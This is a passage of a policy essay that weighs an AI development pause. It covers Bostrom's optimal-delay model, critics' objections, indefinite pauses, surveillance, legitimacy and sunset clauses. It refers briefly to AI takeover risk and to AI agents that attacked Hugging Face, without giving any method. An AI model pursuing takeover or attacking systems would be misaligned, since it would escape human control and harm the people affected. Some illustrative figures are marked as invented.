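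The best delay is longer if the danger is greater and research is slow. With a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but a reader on LessWrong, a forum where he posted the paper, recalculated the figure and found a misprint.) The risk would still be 69% by then, so a launch would probably kill everyone. In the model, launching is better than waiting longer because further research would reduce the danger more slowly than people were dying.

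Faster research doesn't always mean a longer wait. In the model, if a 50% risk fell by half each year, the best delay would be 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, it would be best to launch immediately.

### When the model says never

If safety research makes no progress, waiting only leads to more deaths. The choice is then between launching now and never launching, and in the basic model never launching is better if the risk is above 97%. If the risk keeps falling at a steady rate, however slowly, it eventually gets low enough for a launch to be the better choice. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year, that takes 58 years.

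In Bostrom's model, never launching is the best choice in more cases if people care less about years that are further away. Bostrom also ran the model with a 3% discount rate, so that a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year people wait for it. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth about 18. Without safety progress, launching is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%.

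When progress in reducing the risk is slow, the best delay in the discounted model can be so long that almost everyone the model counts would die before it ended. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 784 years. At the model's death rate, about 25 of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then.

Bostrom then added two more adjustments. He assumed that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch. He also assumed that extra years matter less to people who already expect many, which favours waiting. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

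| Version of the model | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.4 years | 31 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 93 years |
| Also with life twice as good | 6.7 years | 44 years |
| Also with diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 46 years |

The adjustments make little difference when research is fairly quick, but they can triple the delay when it is slow. The model therefore gives stronger support for a short pause than for any particular answer in the cases that most worry pause advocates, where the danger is very high and research makes little progress.

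### How much depends on radical life extension

The figure of 1,400 years looks like the most doubtful part of the model. Changing it in the basic version gives these results:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk at which "now" beats "never" | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 20 years | 138 years |
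| 200 years | 80% | 11 years | 51 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9 years | 31 years |
| 1 million years | Over 99.99% | 9 years | 29 years |

Raising the assumed life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a million hardly changes the best delay, because people who die during the wait lose the same long life as people who die in a failed launch. A LessWrong reader had complained that 1,400 seemed arbitrary, and that with a million the model would have favored an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary.

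The best delay changes more if the benefit is much smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best delay would double in the first example and exceed a century in the second. If it added no years and made life no better, launching would not be worthwhile in the model at any risk above zero. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on superintelligence extending life a great deal, though not forever.

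It also depends on most people getting the treatment. Another reader asked what would happen if only the rich got it. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 more years and everyone else lived 40 more, the average would be under 54 years, and launching now would beat never launching only if the risk was below about 25%.

The model also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of existing AI, raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the best delay in the first example would rise from 9 years to 24. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer pause, even before it arrived, if people could see it coming. One reader objected that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

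Others pointed to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a pause might still have a chance of a longer life. Bostrom thought there was some chance that current methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

The model also omits outcomes worse than death, which makes it too favourable to an early launch. Several readers feared that an AI, or a few people who controlled one, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If those lives were as bad as lives after a successful launch were good, each percentage point of risk of this outcome would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success.

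### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's harshest critics objected to what his model deliberately leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, pointed out that the model ignores future generations and treats people as if they cared only about their own well-being. He imagined asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expected the person to find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

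On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the operation. A surgeon would ask what the patient wants, and most people want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end.

Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending this view as correct. He thought it might be part of a more complicated morality, so its implications were worth working out. He also argued that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because old people might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people might accept an earlier launch for the sake of their parents.

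That reply covers only relatives who are alive now. It doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone now living has died.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that nearly everyone wants this. He thought almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. He added that, by the model's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest version of the model, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble.

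Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, and often leave later generations in debt. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. The evidence on public opinion is mixed. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not consider it uniquely bad.

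#### Two tests of the assumption

Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the optimal delay in the model. One reader recalculated it for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would wait eight months and could expect 1,120 more years of life. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008, and the longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

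A second reader discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest version, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people at random so that the surviving 3% could live another 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it is better for humanity's future than a 97% chance that nobody survives.

Bostrom said the simplest version of the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and letting technology advance. But that difference isn't part of the model, so anyone who uses the model to decide when to launch also needs other moral principles.

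In the basic model, the risk at which to launch stays the same while the actual risk falls, so if the best delay is nine years today, it will be eight years next year. A reader in the same discussion worried that if a model always counts the people alive at the time, the best delay would be the same every year and the launch would never come. This objection seems mistaken, although that could happen if research stalled or if leaders kept changing their standards.

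### The view from the far future

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and judged delay very differently. If humanity survives, its descendants could settle other star systems and flourish for a very long time. If they lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of that future, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. On this view, even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely.

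A delay of millions of years isn't necessarily best, because an engineered disease or some other catastrophe could destroy civilisation for good while the world waits. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this risk, which accumulates over time, against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence.

We can do the same with Bostrom's assumptions about safety research. Call the yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe from other causes *h*, and assume that a successful launch removes it. The chance that humanity's future survives is highest if the launch happens when its risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*). **The values of *h* in the table are invented for illustration.**

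| Who counts | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive (basic model) | 9 years | 31 years |
| All generations, *h* = 1% | 17 years | 64 years |
| All generations, *h* = 0.1% | 38 years | 234 years |
| All generations, *h* = 0.01% | 59 years | 455 years |

Counting future people makes the best delay two to fifteen times as long, but it still lasts only decades or centuries. After that, safety research would have removed so much of the danger from AI that the other dangers would matter more.

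The right value of *h* is very uncertain. One LessWrong reader guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters have about a 1% chance each year, but expected humanity to recover from them within a thousand years. On that view, the chance of a permanent catastrophe is well below 1% a year, and a long wait is fairly safe.

Bostrom's 2026 model gives more weight to disasters from which humanity recovers, because they can still kill most people now alive. If greater danger in the world during a pause doubled the average death rate, the best delay for people now alive would fall from 9 years to about 4. Bostrom thinks this could happen around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because slightly weaker AI systems could help people make biological weapons or set off a war. A pause would leave those systems in use without a more advanced one to defend against them. But if their misuse is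 the main danger, an earlier pause could prevent people from building them.

#### Objections to this view

A LessWrong reader who favours faster AI development rejected the moral basis of *Astronomical Waste*. The reader argued that if 10²³ possible future people count as much as those already alive, everyone now on Earth counts for almost nothing by comparison. The reader would reject that conclusion even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than it seems.

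The argument also assumes that an AI takeover would destroy nearly everything of value. Someone who thinks AI systems could have worthwhile lives would see less to lose in a takeover and would favor a shorter delay. Bostrom (2026) sets that question aside.

The argument's third assumption is that the delay ends, which matters most for a pause with no end date.

### A pause that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett judged that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good. For people who care about the far future, the most serious risk is that the pause becomes permanent. Humanity would then avoid extinction by AI but never get the future the pause was meant to protect. It would also remain exposed to every other danger.

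We can estimate how much of this risk is worth taking. Suppose a launch today would have a risk *p*₀ of destroying humanity's future, a pause would reduce that risk to *p*₁, and there is a chance *q* that the pause never ends. If a permanent pause is as great a loss as extinction, the pause is worthwhile when

*q* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁)

| Risk of launching today | Risk after the pause | Pause is worthwhile if its chance of never ending is below |
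|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 1% | 4% |

People who think superintelligence is very likely to be fatal can therefore accept a large risk that a pause becomes permanent, while those who put the danger at 10% would need to be confident that the pause would end. On the invented entrenchment path described earlier, about 12% of pauses never ended. At that rate, a pause that reduced the risk to 5% would be worthwhile only if the risk of launching today were above about 16%.

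The calculation makes the harshest possible assumption about a permanent pause. People could still live good lives for thousands of years without superintelligence, and if those lives count for something, a higher *q* is acceptable.

A pause would also have to be truly permanent to lose humanity much of the far future. A pause with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would last a thousand years on average, which is a tiny part of a billion-year future. But if other catastrophes also had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, one would have an even chance of happening before the pause ended. A LessWrong reader thought that humanity would probably rebuild after most disasters and that no regime could suppress a technology forever. If both are true, a pause carries little risk for the far future, however long it lasts.

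A very long pause would be almost as bad for people now alive as a permanent one. In the first example, they would lose 87% as much from a century's delay as they would if superintelligence never arrived.

### What the time would be for

All these results depend on *r*, which stands for what people achieve during the pause. If they achieve nothing, a temporary pause has only downsides.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote on X in September 2026 that he thought pausing right away would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He was answering Senator Sanders, who had called for an immediate pause and quoted Patel's description of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reproduces Patel's answer.

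Patel said he would still support a pause when AI systems were about to start improving AI much faster than people can, if its purpose was to make sure that those systems were well monitored, had the right goals and could pass those goals on to the systems they built. He also warned that a global pause could be difficult to sustain. His objection applies most strongly to a pause that starts early and has no stated purpose.

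Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises the views of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers proceed as fast as they can, and saw a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. He wanted developers to stop improving their methods until their security and alignment work was ready.

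The security work is a concrete task to do during a pause. Christiano feared that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, somebody would steal it or the methods behind it. Better security would therefore make later pauses possible. If he is also right that a dangerous system could arrive within a year, the point when Patel would support a pause is close.

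#### Pausing early or late

Bostrom, like Patel, prefers a late pause. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can test it and use it in their work. He suggests that progress might be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower for several years, after which only fundamental research would remain. In this version of the model, the best pause often begins once the system exists and lasts months or a few years.

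Most proposals for an indefinite pause would stop developers before that point, so researchers would never get the rapid progress that Bostrom expects. *We're Not Ready* is more hopeful about what they could do without it. It argues that existing models can teach researchers a huge amount about alignment, and that it could be right to spend decades paused, or alternating between pauses and small steps forward.

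Bostrom's plan also requires the world to stop at the right moment. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that nobody can stop AI development at the precise second when it becomes important, because slowing down takes time. She also thought a pause now would make a later one more likely. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) accepted that an immediate pause would be hard to arrange but expected a late one to be even harder.

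#### Example

Suppose the risk of launching is 50%, an early pause cuts it by 10% a year, and a late pause halves it every year because researchers can study the finished system. If the late pause happens, the best delay is 3.9 years, the risk at launch is about 3%, and people now alive can expect 1,230 more years of life. With an early pause, they can expect 910. If the late pause doesn't happen and developers launch immediately, people now alive can expect 700.

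For people now alive, planning for a late pause is better than pausing early as long as the chance that the late pause fails to happen is below about 60%. For someone who cares only about the risk of extinction, that chance has to be below about a third. Above that, the late plan is more dangerous than the early pause, which ends with a launch at 19% risk.

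## Whether an indefinite pause would be legitimate

A pause could prevent more deaths than it caused and still be illegitimate. It might require powers that no government should have, such as putting a camera in every home, even if a freely elected parliament voted for them. Or the people who imposed it might have no right to do so. A dictator, for example, would lack that right even if enforcing the pause took only a few inspectors at data centres.

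### Why a long pause might need a world government

Barnett had two reasons for thinking that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. The first was that countries would gain too much by leaving it. Tax havens persist despite governments' repeated efforts to get rid of them, because a country that cuts its taxes on capital attracts money from all the others. Barnett thought the reward for leaving an AI pause would be far greater. Only an authority that could overrule every country could enforce the pause, and creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

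The second reason is that training will become cheap. Once people can build dangerous AI at home, an authority that wants to stop them has to know what they do there.

Belrose reached a similar conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that even if governments managed to set up a global pause, the institutions enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

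The main source for this argument is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom described two capacities that could protect a world that drew one:

- Preventive policing lets a state stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act.
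- Global governance lets the world stop states from doing dangerous things, even when they have strong reasons to do them.

The danger determines which capacity the world needs. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its own citizens closely, and global governance would have to deal with any state that refused. If only a few states had a dangerous weapon, global governance might be enough.

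Bostrom illustrated extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* does not recommend building a system of mass surveillance and global governance, and it gives no verdict on whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Those dangers include despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government that never allows anyone to try an alternative. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often misread Bostrom, whose claim that mass surveillance would be necessary applied only to cases like a pandemic.

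Frontier AI could move from one of Bostrom's categories to the other as training gets cheaper.

| What forbidden training needs | Whom enforcement has to watch | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Governments, big companies and chip makers | Global governance |
| A few dozen chips | Also small firms, universities and researchers | Global governance and some policing |
| A home computer | Everyone who owns one | Global governance and mass surveillance |

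The case for a strong international authority therefore applies from the first day of a pause, but the case for mass surveillance only if the cost of training falls far enough.

### Whether people would choose tyranny over AI

Stein-Perlman told Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that a pause would raise the risk only slightly. He found it hard to imagine Western countries accepting Bostrom's surveillance system. He expected people and states to drop a pause if it came to depend on such a system.

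Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about treaties, which usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. Many people who dislike AI might support a ban until it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers.

Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. People can therefore end up under such a government, but most of them never chose it in order to enforce a treaty. Stein-Perlman's prediction seems more plausible for democracies than for countries whose citizens have no say.

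His reply has a cost, though. It defends a pause against the charge of tyranny by conceding that the pause would end.

#### Example

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a pause lasts until enforcement has to reach home computers. If governments then have a 10% chance of choosing mass surveillance, the pause has a 4% chance of leading to tyranny and a 36% chance of collapsing at that point. If more determined governments have a 50% chance of choosing surveillance, tyranny and collapse each have a 20% chance.

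In this example, any change in attitudes that makes tyranny less likely also makes the pause more likely to collapse late, when overhang does the most harm. An advocate therefore can't answer the overhang objection by saying the pause will hold and also answer the tyranny objection by saying people will abandon it.

Stein-Perlman avoids this contradiction. He agreed with Barnett that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, and thought most of the benefit of pushing for a pause would come in other ways. People who want a pause to last until somebody solves alignment, however long that takes, need a different answer to it.

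### Monitoring chips instead of people

They could answer that inspectors would monitor chips and leave ordinary people alone. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, someone with a gaming computer or even a small cluster would not be inspected.

The draft also bans research, so it requires some surveillance of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Even 80,000 would be only about one person in 100,000 worldwide, but those people would lose some privacy.

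Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They suggest limiting the risk through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. Those precedents make the proposed powers less novel but don't show they would be harmless.

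This defence works for as long as the limits on research do. Scher and colleagues wrote that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. If cheap training made such monitoring necessary, they would have to give up either the pause or their objection to it.

Long bans don't always need a police state. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that California has effectively stopped most house building, which people a century ago might have thought only a police state could do. But nobody can build a house in secret, so California is a poor comparison for an AI project on a home computer, though a good one for a project the size of a small town.

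Some of the damage could outlast the pause. Barnett thought distrust created by a surveillance state might persist, just as voters in eastern Germany still support socialist politicians more than western Germans do, decades after reunification. Even so, he would prefer a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

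### Consent within a country

A legislature can ban a technology without asking each citizen, as it does with certain drugs and weapons. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht describes such a moratorium as one version of an AI pause in *Press Play To Continue*, and thinks its supporters are mistaken about the politics even if they are right about the risks. But if Congress passed the bill, it would have the same democratic authority as any other law.

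That authority is weaker when a pause comes about without a vote. If a regulator gradually tightened its rules until no developer could meet them, the country would have a ban that no elected body had approved. Authority can also fade, because a law can stay in force long after most voters have turned against it.

The October 2025 superintelligence statement requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition, but sets no such condition for imposing or keeping it. If the public were evenly split, a ban already in place would continue.

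### Countries that never agreed

A worldwide pause would also bind people whose governments had rejected it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a "legitimate authority" should be able to order a global halt, such as the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries.

The UN Security Council could bind nearly every country to a pause, because UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out its decisions, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order. A coalition's treaty binds only the countries that join, and the American government has no general right to make laws for other countries. The Charter also forbids countries to use force against each other except with the Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack, and it would be hard to describe a training run as an armed attack.

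The United States and China, which would control the MIRI agreement at first, have about 21% of the world's population. The United States, the only one of the two with competitive national elections, has about 4%.

Scher and colleagues justify this partly by the need for quick decisions and partly by the danger, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Bostrom acknowledged that if preventing devastation were all that mattered, it would theoretically be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on the rest of the world, and the means would not need to be fully legitimate.

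A mistaken belief in danger could also lead to war. Barnett recalled that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Russell thought this was the best way to prevent nuclear annihilation but later changed his mind. His example is a good reason to demand strong evidence before coercing anyone, although the world's survival since then doesn't prove that the nuclear danger was small.

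A pause that governments joined voluntarily would require much less force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that care only about their own interests, and finds that a moratorium is each country's best strategy if losing control of AI would harm it enough. The paper argues that countries may be closer to that point than people assume, citing evidence that includes opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. But the declaration didn't commit any of them to stop training models, so it is weak evidence that they would consent to a pause.

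### Binding later generations

Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument against laws with no end date in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He thought that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults living at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

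At the death rate in Bostrom's timing model, half of the people alive when a pause began would be dead after about 28 years.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal a law they dislike, and replied that repeal is difficult because factions capture legislatures, private interests mislead legislators and every proposal meets obstacles. Madison answered in February 1790 that laws which kept expiring would cause violent struggles and make property insecure. He thought people could tacitly consent to an old law by not revoking it.

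Madison's reply works only if people can repeal the law. A later generation of Americans could repeal a national pause, with some difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, they would need China's approval to lift the worldwide ban, and leaving the agreement would not free them to build superintelligence, so their silence would be poor evidence of consent.

But building superintelligence could bind later generations even more. It could cause human extinction, which, unlike a pause, can't be reversed. Even if all went well technically, later generations might be stuck with whatever institutions the first superintelligence helped to set up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that very rapid growth from AI could make a global government more likely, and that its constitution might last for an extremely long time. Anyone who objects to a pause because it might produce a permanent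 world government has to compare that risk with the risk that not pausing would produce one.

### People who can't wait

A pause would do the most harm to people who may die before it ends. Bostrom argued in a 2026 paper that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. Many governments give extra weight to the worst off in setting policy. If they did so here, the best launch date would be earlier than it would be if they weighted everyone's interests equally.

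#### Example

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launch it now, and a 5% chance if they wait ten years. An 80-year-old with a 40% chance of living ten more years has an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits if they launch now, but only 38% (0.4 × 0.95) if they wait. For a healthy 20-year-old, who is almost certain to live ten more years, waiting raises that chance from 80% to about 94%.

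No single launch date is best for both the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old. Some people would side with the 20-year-old, arguing that the 80-year-old has already had a full life. Bostrom rejected that view and cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

Even if an early launch would benefit the ill and the poor, it doesn't follow that they have agreed to it. Bostrom noted that what people want can differ from what would be best for them, for example because they care about their grandchildren. Many may also doubt that the benefits would reach them.

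There is also a limit to what patients' consent could justify. In the United States, a 2018 law lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take drugs that regulators haven't approved. Those patients risk their own lives, whereas a patient who agreed to an early launch of superintelligence would also be accepting a risk for eight billion other people.

### The risk that developers impose

A company that builds superintelligence doesn't ask everyone's permission either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%, as Scher and colleagues note, yet Anthropic continues to develop frontier AI. People who live near a planned nuclear power station usually get a hearing, but nearly everyone on earth would bear this risk, and most of them have no vote in any country where a leading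 AI company operates.

Belrose argued that the burden of proof lies with those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. That default is reasonable for products that mainly affect their buyers. But developers of medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors must satisfy a regulator before selling or operating them, because a failure could kill people who had no way to judge the danger. If superintelligence belongs in that group, its developers carry the burden of proof.

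Scher and colleagues also argue that going ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny than their agreement does. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that an agreed international halt seems less likely to enable authoritarian rule than other ways of halting AI, though this doesn't compare a halt with going ahead. A pause may also only postpone the concentration of power, since someone will control the first superintelligence whenever it arrives, and the extra years help only if people use them to decide who that should be.

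Neither side can claim that its policy is neutral, because both policies affect people who never agreed to them. A pause withholds possible cures, and development exposes people to danger. Doing nothing is also a choice, because development continues unless there is a decision to stop it.

### Selling a long pause as a short one

People who vote for a six-month pause haven't agreed to a ten-year one. Bostrom warned that governments could present a pause as brief and then let it become a permanent ban in practice. If its promoters expected that from the start, they would have obtained consent by deception.

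According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the 2023 open letter. They had signed it as a compromise, while favouring various other positions. Manheim told Barnett that hardly anyone in the debate was discussing the kind of pause the letter described. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed it and he was entitled to take their words at face value.

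This was probably not deception, since Yudkowsky openly asked for an indefinite moratorium and Manheim wrote that he wanted some restrictions to be permanent. Coalitions often unite behind a demand that none of their members would have chosen alone. But a voter who had read only the letter could not have known that some of its supporters wanted much more.

Conversely, people might campaign for an indefinite pause without wanting one. Stein-Perlman thought an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but that campaigning for it did more good than harm. Barnett objected that expecting to fail and get something better instead doesn't justify campaigning for something harmful.

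Someone can also honestly support a short pause while thinking it may have to last longer, but they should say so and name the evidence that would justify an extension. A useful test is whether they would accept a law that ended the pause automatically.

### Sunset clauses, renewal votes and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Jefferson wanted laws to work this way, so that supporters would have to win a vote to keep a law instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it.

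The best-known evidence comes from emergency laws, which governments often pass quickly and describe as temporary.

| Emergency power | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British anti-terrorism law, 1974 | 6 months | Parliament renewed or replaced it for over 25 years, then made a permanent law |
| American national emergency over Iran, 1979 | 1 year at a time | Presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades |
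| 16 surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act, 2001 | 4 years | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020 |
| British detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial, 2001 | 15 months | Parliament renewed it twice, then replaced it in 2005 after a court ruling |
| Canadian powers of preventive arrest, 2001 | 5 years | They lapsed in 2007, and Parliament restored them in 2013 |
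| French state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days | Parliament extended it six times, then moved several powers into ordinary law in 2017 |
| British Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 2 years, with a vote every 6 months | MPs kept it at each vote, and most temporary powers ended in 2022 |

Only the Canadian powers ended at the first opportunity. Some of the renewals look like habit. American law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but Congress did not vote on ending one until 2019. British MPs debated the Coronavirus Act for about 90 minutes in September 2020 before voting 330 to 24 to keep it.

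Sunset clauses still had some effect. They forced Congress to reconsider its surveillance powers several times, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records as part of a renewal. The British pandemic powers mostly ended on time, once the emergency had eased. These seven cases are well known and not a random sample, so they don't show how often sunset clauses work in general.

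Emergency laws may make sunset clauses look weaker than they would be for an AI pause. These laws give powers to the government, which then asks the legislature to renew them. A pause would instead restrict rich companies, which would lobby for it to expire. A closer comparison may be the 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which manufacturers and gun owners opposed. Congress gave the ban a ten-year limit and let it expire in 2004.

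Treaties can have end dates as well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the people of 1995 the choice that Jefferson thought every generation should have. They extended the treaty indefinitely, so the next generation has no set date to decide again.

**Renewal votes.** The rules for renewal matter as much as the date, because the United States Senate's 60-vote rule would let a minority end a pause by blocking its renewal. Congress could avoid this by guaranteeing a simple-majority vote on renewal, as it has done for some trade agreements. A separate vote on the pause would also test support for it better than renewal through a clause in a spending law.

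**Independent review.** A reviewer could tell legislators whether the reasons for a pause still held. Britain has an independent reviewer of its terrorism laws, who can see secret material and publishes reports but can't end a power. Courts can have more effect. In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled that the detention of foreign suspects was incompatible with human rights. Parliament had twice renewed the power, but replaced it within three months of the ruling. A court could rule on whether an AI pause respected people's rights, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether superintelligence was safe.

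A serious disadvantage of a sunset clause is that it could cause the sudden jump that the overhang objection to an AI pause predicts. Developers would know the expiry date in advance and could buy chips to prepare. If a renewal vote failed by a narrow margin, the whole limit would disappear at once.

Legislators could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what happens if a vote fails. For example, the limit on training could rise in small steps over several years instead of vanishing. Legislators could also set an earlier expiry date for the powers to inspect chips and question researchers, so that voters could withdraw the powers they feared most without releasing all the accumulated computing power on the same day.
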